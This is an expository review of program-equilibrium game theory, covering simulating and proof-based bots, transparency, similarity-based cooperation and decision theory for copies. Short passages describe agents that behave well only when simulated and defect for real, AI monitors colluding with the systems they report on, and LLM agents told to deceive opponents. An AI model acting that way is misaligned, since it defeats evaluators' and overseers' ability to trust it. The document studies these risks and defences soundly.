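Another game from the same paper shows how an opponent can take advantage of this. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2, or greedy, keeping everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the copy is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability g, player 2 can expect

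(1 − g)(2 + 4g).

Always being fair gives $2, but being greedy a quarter of the time gives $2.25. Simulating more rounds of an imagined repeated game doesn't help, because player 2's program can base its choice on a number that stays the same in every round.

Player 1 can do better by simulating player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sending the money only if both copies are fair. Player 2 then expects

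(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never more than $2. Being fair is now a best reply. But player 1 can safely run two simulations only because player 2's program is one that simply returns "fair" without running anything. If both programs started two simulations each, they would face the same explosion as in the three-player case.

The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this difficulty because each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. A punishment therefore lowers the offender's payoff by the same amount on average, whether or not it coincides with the offence. For games like this, Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers can sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give every player strictly more than their minimax value. Their three-player game also has this property. If player 2 defects with probability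 q, it gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below 1/6.

In other games, the timing of punishments matters. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share, and if all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and all three get 9, but a lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector.

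Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two independently detects this in simulation with probability at most 3/4, so both hire a lawyer with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 can expect at least 10.75. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still gets about 10.66. Either way, she does better than by cooperating.

No cleverer use of simulation solves this. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other programs' code only to run it, and that do not deliberately run for ever when another program defects. Such a program's depth is the number of levels of simulation below it, which depends on its random numbers. The proof that the pirates cannot sustain full cooperation then goes roughly like this:

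1. A program can detect a defection only if its own depth is greater than the depth at which the other program starts to defect.
2. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects whenever it does so. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 and beyond. To deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

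Tennenholtz's programs can sustain full cooperation here because they compare program texts, which detects any change with certainty. So without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome in his theorem. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes it can reach.

### Do different FairBots cooperate?

Two designers who have never spoken might choose different methods, so that one writes a program that runs its opponent and the other writes a program that looks for proofs. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that these programs would still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

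Let E be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot", and let F be "the proof-based FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot". PA can prove two things from the code:

- □E → F, because the proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of E.
- F → E, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies an opponent that cooperates.

Together these give □E → E, and Löb's theorem then gives E. The proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the other.

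PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the condition to require defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot loses ε on average.

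This makes coordination much easier than with CliqueBot, which defects against all these programs. The designers don't have to agree on source code or even on a method, although the designer of a PrudentBot still has to allow for the other side's ε. The result covers only programs that aim at full cooperation by both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld also mostly ignores limits on proof length, though he acknowledges that they matter more for PrudentBot.

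People entering real tournaments may not choose any of these programs. Filan, who took part in a tournament for programs that could read each other, recalled that many entries simply searched the other program for text that signalled cooperation. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words other programs searched for and defected anyway.

### Paying to simulate the other player

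So far, each program could run the other without lowering its own payoff. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so lowers that player's payoff.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company split equally. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines because the company would gain by defecting.

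Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, the company would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides randomise:

- The company defects with probability 7/100. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of a simulation.
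- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. The company can then expect $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, since 1/6 of $150,000 is $25,000.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, so both do better than if she walked away. Walking away remains an equilibrium, in which the company would probably defect and Alice does not check. If simulation becomes cheaper, the company defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more often, because her 5/6 probability depends only on the company's payoffs.

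Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. More exactly, it must be true that both would gain if that player could publicly commit to an action beforehand. (The proof also assumes that the simulator's choice among equally good replies never matters to the other player.)

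In other games, simulation can harm one player or both. When one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the simulator and so harm the other. As an example of harm to both, suppose two people could start a profitable business, and the first would then protect their own share with a password. If the second could learn the password by simulating the first, the first would refuse to join, and both would lose the profit.

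These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where the simulation reveals only the probabilities.

In one version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if the other player cooperates and loses 100 if he defects. That player, Bob, sends a robot that cooperates with a fixed probability. Once Alice has paid to simulate the robot, the fee is spent, so she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to send a more reliable one. But Alice's average gain from trusting a robot at that threshold is zero, so she can't recover her fee, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

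Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also choose partial trust, where she gains 10 if the robot cooperates and loses only 25 if it defects. She prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least about 88 per cent of the time (75/85). Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to send a robot that reliable. Its reliability leaves Alice enough profit to pay for a cheap simulation. Learning only probabilities can even help where privacy matters, because it would not reveal a randomly chosen password.

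All of this depends on Alice simulating the same agent she later deals with. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might show her false code or change the code afterwards. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction, because otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect when real money is at stake. This may become harder to ensure as agents become more capable.

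## When code is only partly readable, or learned rather than written

In the cases so far, each program could read or run the other player's entire program. Real agents usually know less about each other. One agent may be able to question another without seeing its code, or may know only that the same company built them both. Agents may also be neural networks that learned how to respond to each other, so nobody wrote the rule they follow.

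### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial reading by giving each program a belief instead of the other program's code. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program the other player might have submitted. A *transparency map* τ determines this belief. If player 2 submits program π, player 1's program receives the belief τ(π). Under full transparency, τ(π) assigns probability 1 to π. With no transparency, τ(π) is the same whatever π is, so player 1's program receives no information about π.

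A program can use its belief by working out which programs on the list it would cooperate with and adding up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call the program's *caution*.

Suppose that DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, has a caution of 0.8. It assigns probability 0.85 to the other program being CooperateBot and 0.15 to its being DefectBot. Because 0.85 exceeds 0.8, DupocBot cooperates, and if the other program is DefectBot, DupocBot gets −1. DupocBot can therefore be exploited under partial transparency, though not under full transparency.

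### When partial reading changes nothing

Information about a program is useful only if it reveals how the program will act. Tests, for example, are useless if the program can recognise them and act differently in the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if something like this is always possible. More exactly, take any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action. There must be another program that looks the same to the other player and takes that action when it receives that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player randomises, and its proof is short:

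1. Take a program equilibrium in which player 1's program plays a and player 2's program plays b. Suppose that some other action x would be a better reply to b.
2. Player 1 could then submit a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays x.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play b. Player 1 would gain, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.
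4. So a is a best reply to b. By the same argument b is a best reply to a, and the two actions form a Nash equilibrium.
5. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can submit programs that always play its two actions. Neither player can then influence the other's action, so neither gains by switching programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the first three steps, that player must defect, because defecting is always the better reply. The other player would get −1 by cooperating but can secure at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too.

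The condition fails under full transparency, where no two programs look the same. For cases in between, the theorem does not establish how much information is enough to make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always helps. Greater transparency lets programs detect more deviations, but it changes the beliefs they receive and so may change what they do.

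### Eight programs with full transparency

If the players must choose from a short list of programs, a computer can find every equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues did this for eight programs, using the standard payoffs.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| DupocBot | If it can prove that the other program will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that the other program will defect |
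| TitForTatBot | If the other program cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it |

The players may also choose a program at random. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups.

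| Outcome | What each player submits | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| Both cooperate with probability 11/18 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 1.5 |
| Both always defect | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 |

Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, because the other two programs, CooperateBot (with probability c) and TitForTatBot (with probability t), can be exploited. Each player earns 2 in such an equilibrium, so switching to another program must not earn more than 2. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, so 3c must be at most 2. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must also be at most 2. Together, these limits mean that c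 + t is at most 8/9.

To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a large population whose members meet at random. A program's share x of the population changes at the rate

x × (the program's payoff − the average payoff),

so programs that do better than average become more common. Game theorists call this *replicator dynamics*. All 1,000 simulated populations, each starting from a random mixture of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived as well, in 37 only one of these two did, and in 8 DupocBot was alone. Once the exploiters have gone, the three programs all earn 2, so none of them drives out the others.

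These results depend on which programs are on the list. Every population still reached full cooperation when Duclaux and colleagues removed CupodBot and when they added four more programs. One of those four, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's, and it survived alongside DupocBot in every run.

With only two "troll" programs added, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. One troll defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. DefectBot therefore earns 3 from it and DupocBot earns nothing, which makes it hard for DupocBot to spread when it is rare. All the lists included DupocBot, and none included CliqueBot.

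The outcomes for two of the 36 pairs of programs also depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search fails, which is still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that these proofs exceed the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

### How cooperation changes with transparency

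In further experiments, Duclaux and colleagues made the eight programs harder to tell apart. Each program's belief about its opponent gave the most weight to programs similar to the actual opponent. The researchers measured similarity either by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, or by code, counting the edits needed to turn one program into the other.

To compare the two methods, they defined a transparency level between 0 and 1. This is the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that drawing one program at random from the belief removes on average. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so at a level of 0.5 the draw provides 1.5 bits.

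At each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some threshold of transparency and remained one at every higher level.

| Caution | Threshold, similarity by behaviour | Threshold, similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. With a caution of 0.8 and similarity measured by behaviour, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48. In three narrow ranges below the thresholds, populations never settled, and pairs cooperated about a fifth of the time.

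Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on cases where such cooperation is harmful. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, the two may collude instead. Their results suggest that limiting what the systems can learn about each other would make collusion harder.

The sharp thresholds depend on the same assumption about proof length. Without it, cooperation is also possible in some separate ranges of low transparency. The thresholds also depend on the programs using a simple rule that only adds up probabilities. A fixed formula turns the opponent's actual program into a belief about it, and whenever transparency is above zero, two programs that differ by the chosen measure produce different beliefs. A program that knew the formula could therefore identify its opponent exactly, even at a transparency of 0.01.

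### Seeing only how similar the other policy is

It is also hard in practice for two neural networks to read each other in full, because at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself, and successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each policy a single number measuring how much the two policies differ. A mediator might provide this number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

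In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ, and its policy cooperates if the difference it sees is at most θ. That difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, both policies see 1/4 + Z. The first then cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount d. Its own policy now cooperates only if d + Z is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d. The other policy cooperates with probability 1 − d. With the standard payoffs, player 1 expects

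3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d.

It saves 2d in costs but loses 3d in gifts. (Oesterheld and colleagues add 1 to all the payoffs, which does not affect the comparison.) A small difference makes cooperation only slightly less likely, unlike with CliqueBot.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number can sustain the same outcomes as full mutual reading does in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Their proof uses a specially designed measure that is 0 if the players submit an agreed pair of policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its agreed part if it receives 0 and punishes if it receives 1. Under such a measure, two policies can count as identical even if one always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

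Their other main theorem shows that a more natural measure rules out such unequal bargains. It applies to symmetric games in which, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each payoff is a sum of separate amounts for the two players' actions. The measure has to meet three conditions:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- A player can look as different as possible from the other while playing (almost) any strategy it likes.

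Then both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, provided no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Roughly, this is because a player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. In the threshold example, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, but both players do best with a threshold of 1. They therefore have no reason to disagree about which equilibrium to choose, whereas players of a program game might.

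### Can networks learn it?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A network cooperates by closely matching the outputs of one complicated function and defects by matching those of another. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The networks received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed. They trained in turns, each improving its own payoff against the other's current policy.

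Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. Cooperating with similar policies is a best reply only if the other network already does the same. Against a network that ignores similarity, the best reply is to defect, so neither network has a reason to change first. Hutter found the same problem in 2020 with programs that could see each other completely.

The researchers then pretrained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. When the networks were later trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to the payoff for mutual cooperation than to that for mutual defection, and the two players' payoffs differed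 by about 0.04 on average.

So this kind of cooperation can at least partly survive selfish training. But the first stage gave the networks most of the solution. They cooperated almost fully after it, then lost some of that cooperation in the second stage. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that practising against random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to exploit it.

### A threshold for selfish learning

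Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculate when selfish learning moves towards cooperation. In their basic model, each player chooses a number. If player 1 chooses θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂, player 1 cooperates with probability

p = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Player 2's probability q is σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ turns any number into a probability. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other, as in the ordinary game.

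Both players start near 0, where each cooperates about half the time. Each then keeps adjusting its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff, a method known as *gradient ascent*. At 0, σ rises at a rate of 1/4. If player 1 increases θ₁ slightly, p therefore rises at a rate of 1/4 and q at a rate of γ/4. With the standard payoffs, player 1 gets 3q − p, which changes at the rate

3 × γ/4 − 1/4 = (3γ − 1)/4.

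This is positive when γ is above 1/3, so the players move towards cooperation above that threshold and towards defection below it. The threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains.

For any symmetric game with two actions, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. If R + T − P − S is positive, the threshold is

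γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Todorov and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which has a threshold of 3/7. They simulated learning in this game and three others at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts for each. In every game, cooperation began close to the predicted threshold.

The threshold predicts the direction of learning near the starting point, but the players may not end up in equilibrium. With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.7, once both numbers reach 5, the highest value allowed, both players are almost certain to cooperate and each gets about 2. If player 1 then switched to −4, its own chance of cooperating would fall to 0.38 but player 2's only to 0.90, so player 1 would get 2.32. Gradient ascent doesn't lead player 1 to this switch because any small reduction makes player 1 worse off. Todorov and colleagues found a similar profitable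 switch in their own Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.7, but none at γ = 1.5.

The coupling is fixed in this basic model, but Todorov and colleagues also replaced the formula with a small neural network whose coupling could change during training. When the coupling started at 1.5, above the threshold, the players learned to cooperate. When behaviour initially responded to neither player's number, training did not reliably find a high enough coupling, although the network could represent one. At such a start, a small change in either number has almost no effect on what anyone does, so gradient ascent has little signal to follow. The experiment covered only five random starts per condition in four small games, but its result fits Oesterheld and colleagues' finding that networks rarely discover conditional cooperation without help.

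### Language models that read and write programs

A language model can write a conditional program directly, without finding one by gradient ascent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models read strategic code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. For each program, they asked 12 models whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version of the test, they removed the comments and replaced all names with meaningless ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

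| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning step by step | Meaningless names, immediate answer | Meaningless names, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

(The researchers did not ask o4-mini to reason step by step, because it is built to reason before it answers.) The better models evidently followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising familiar names. They made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But the question they answered was easier than the one a player faces in a program game, which is how the other program will respond to the player's own code.

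In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program could read the other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs and wrote new programs, ten times in all. They also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. When one player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

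Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions: to maximise their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or to do so using deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs and rated the deceptive agents as trying hardest to exploit their opponents. The deceptive agents did not score much better than those opponents. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types.

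The researchers also applied replicator dynamics to the average scores. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

These results are weak evidence that reading code makes cooperation possible, because the programs played each other for ten rounds and could also respond to each other's past moves. The agents seem to have relied mostly on those moves. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to tit for tat, which ignores the opponent's code.

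## Playing against an exact copy

Suppose two players know only that they are running the same program on the same input. Neither can read or run the other's code, and unlike CliqueBot, neither checks whether the programs match. If the program is deterministic, they will make the same choice. People disagree about whether this gives either player a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

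Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is the same disagreement as the one about Newcomb's problem. In his version of the dilemma, two separated prisoners may each take $1,000. Each gets $1,000,000 exactly when the other leaves his $1,000, and nothing he does affects whether the other leaves it. Newcomb's problem is the same, with the predictor's forecast in place of the other prisoner's choice.

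According to Lewis, the million only has to depend on some process from which one could predict the choice. Nobody has to make a prediction, before the choice or after it. The best such process is a replica of the agent in a replica of his situation. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, but the easiest one to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

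José Luis Bermúdez objected that a prisoner who is sure of a match no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two of the four outcomes have become impossible. Céspedes (2013) defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*. The objection is also weaker with the prizes Lewis chose. They give the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT and CDT disagree even when a match is only slightly more likely than not and all four outcomes are still quite likely.

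### The arguments for defecting and for cooperating

Suppose two runs of a deterministic program are in identical rooms far apart. They play for the standard payoffs, and each cares only about its own payoff.

Lewis thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are that they will choose alike. Neither run's choice causally affects the other's, so defecting dominates just as it does against a stranger. Knowing that they will match gives each run evidence about the other's choice but no influence over it.

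The argument for cooperating is that the two runs cannot choose differently, so the outcomes worth 3 and −1 cannot occur. Suppose each room has a whiteboard. Whatever one run writes on its board also appears on the other, so neither run could win a prize for making the boards differ. Leslie (1991) says that an agent "quasi-causes" what its double does. He grants that this is not true causation, but thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that something gets done. In Leslie's view, Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points.

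Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that its copy will defect. Under CDT, the expected value of cooperating is 3 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.97, and the expected value of defecting is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. But an agent that cooperates against an exact copy gets 2, and one that defects gets 0. Defenders of cooperation conclude that the agent shouldn't expect to get either of the numbers CDT compares. A causal theorist would answer that the numbers give the value of each act while the agent's opinion about its copy stays fixed, and aren't forecasts of what the agent will get if it turns out to cooperate or defect.

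Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. That complaint is harder to make here, because the gift of 3 comes from another player's ordinary choice. But Lewis's answer to the argument from riches still applies, because a cooperator has a cooperative partner and, on the causal view, would have got 3 by defecting.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reports a test of the argument for cooperating on people who were not copies. In 1983 he wrote to 20 friends and asked each for a single choice, C or D, which would count against all 19 others. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their pairing, two defectors $1 each, and a lone defector $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would therefore get $57, and if everyone defected, $19. He hoped they would reason as follows:

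1. If reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer.
2. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
3. Each player is better off if everyone cooperates.
4. So reasoning leads to cooperation.

He called a group of players *superrational* if they are all rational, all rely on the others to be rational, all rely on the others to rely on this, and so on.

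Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each, and any one of them would have got $39 by defecting. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than Hofstadter's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting.

One of the friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed the others were like him and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was about right. Then he defected, because defecting pays more however many others cooperate. He had used his inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but he didn't use his final decision as evidence too.

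### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls arguments like Hofstadter's the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, but denies that this lets either of them choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. He argues that each player must first work out what is rational by comparing their own options while holding the other's action fixed. This comparison favours defecting, so both defect, and their choices match because both have reasoned correctly.

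Hofstadter partly anticipated this. He warned that it is misleading to tell the players to take their pick, and compared them to two schoolchildren in different places who each divide 507 by 13. Neither child chooses the answer or affects the other, but both get 39. The analogy also shows a gap in his argument. A child who would win a bigger prize if the answer were 49 can't conclude that it is 49. Similarly, rational players might all be better off if reason favoured cooperating, but that doesn't show that reason does favour it. Step 4 needs the further premise, which Binmore denies, that the rational choice is whichever one works out best when all rational players make it.

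His objection is weaker when the players are exact copies. Two runs of the same program give the same output whether or not the program is rational, so the argument doesn't have to start from a claim about what rationality requires. It needs only the claims that the agent gets 2 if its program returns "cooperate" and 0 if it returns "defect".

A deterministic program can return only one action. If it defects, the statement "if it had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too" starts from an impossibility, and so does "if it had cooperated, its copy would still have defected". In formal logic, both are trivially true. A critic could raise this as an objection, but the same difficulty affects every choice a deterministic agent makes, even when it is alone. To compare its options, the agent has to imagine doing something it will not do while holding some things fixed. Binmore and Lewis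 hold the copy's action fixed, and their opponents don't. So the argument for cooperating with an exact copy is not a simple confusion, but it doesn't refute CDT either, since a causal theorist rejects the way it compares the options.

The two sides agree about what to do before the copying. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a game for 20 players in which a cooperator gives each of the others $2 and a defector takes $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Suppose an agent learns today that someone will copy it tonight and have the copies play this game tomorrow. Under CDT, it should bind itself today to cooperate, just as it would bind itself to one-box before the predictor had studied it, but doing so does not help with copies that already exist.

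### How similar the other player must be

Most replicas are imperfect. Let a be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and let b be its probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Under EDT, with the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3a − 1 and defecting is worth 3b. Cooperating is better when

a − b > 1/3.

The agent's cooperation therefore has to raise the probability of the other's by more than a third, which is the amount the agent gives up by cooperating divided by the size of the gift. If the chance of a match is m whatever the agent does, then a is m and b is 1 − m, and the condition becomes m > 2/3. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller amount to the larger. That ratio is 1/1,000 for his prizes and 1/3 for the standard payoffs.

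| Other player | a | b | a − b | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deterministic copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cooperating |
| Matches 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Cooperating |
| Matches 60 per cent of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Defecting |
| Usually cooperates anyway | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.25 | Defecting |

The player in the last row will almost certainly match an agent that cooperates, but would probably cooperate with a defector too.

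Many differences between near copies do not affect a or b. Oesterheld's examples are a forgotten childhood memory, some skill at basketball, and a letter printed in another font. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about hair colour and height. The values of a and b depend on how the two players make this particular decision. As a simple model, suppose the other player goes through the same reasoning as the agent with probability s, and otherwise acts independently of it. Then a − b equals s, so EDT recommends cooperating if s is above 1/3.

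When there are more players, a weaker similarity between them is enough to justify cooperating. In Oesterheld's game for 20, an agent gains $5 by defecting and $2 for each other player who cooperates, so its cooperation has to raise the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, or each of the 19 others' chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points. But Oesterheld thinks the argument rarely applies to people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices.

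Exact copies can also act differently if each makes its own random draws. Suppose the shared program cooperates with probability p. Let a be the probability that the other copy cooperates if the agent cooperates, and b the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. If the agent already knows p, it learns nothing about the other's action from its own, so a equals b and EDT recommends defecting. If it knows only that p is either 0 or 1, it can infer p from its own action, and EDT recommends cooperating. If it considers every value of p equally likely, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3, which is exactly the threshold at which EDT rates the two actions equally. An agent that treats itself as choosing p for both runs, as in the version of FDT that ranks policies, has an expected payoff of 2p, so it sets p to 1.

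### Copies that learn different things

Learning what the other players will choose can remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's stories, you are about to post a card saying "C" to the organiser of the 20-player game. The postal worker has read all the cards for years and predicts them almost perfectly. He tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and hands your card back. Your choice no longer gives you any useful evidence about theirs. You now expect $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, so EDT recommends defecting.

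The postal worker tells all the players his predictions, so they all have the same reason to defect. They would have that reason even if he had told everyone that all the others would cooperate. Each player benefits from the information, but because they all receive it, they get $5 each instead of $38. Oesterheld therefore recommends deciding beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker says. The same kind of commitment would help an EDT agent who is about to look into Newcomb's transparent boxes.

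A smaller difference in input may or may not lead the copies to choose differently. Suppose one copy sees a light, which signals that the other has already chosen, and the other copy sees no light. If the program ignores the light, the two choices still match. But the program might contain a line of reasoning like "the other choice is already made, so I may as well defect", which only the copy that sees the light would follow. To estimate a and b, the agent has to predict how its own program would respond to an input it has not received.

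### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

An EDT agent needs only a and b. An FDT agent also needs to know whether the other player is computing the same thing, and there may not always be a fact about that. In his critique of FDT, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be running a different algorithm, or the same one in a country where people write negative numbers differently. He argues that nothing in the calculator itself determines which is true, because that depends on how people interpret the display.

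The same question arises for Lewis's abacus, which replicates a person only under some complicated translation between bead positions and the person's states. If any translation is acceptable, almost any process with enough states could count as a replica of the agent.

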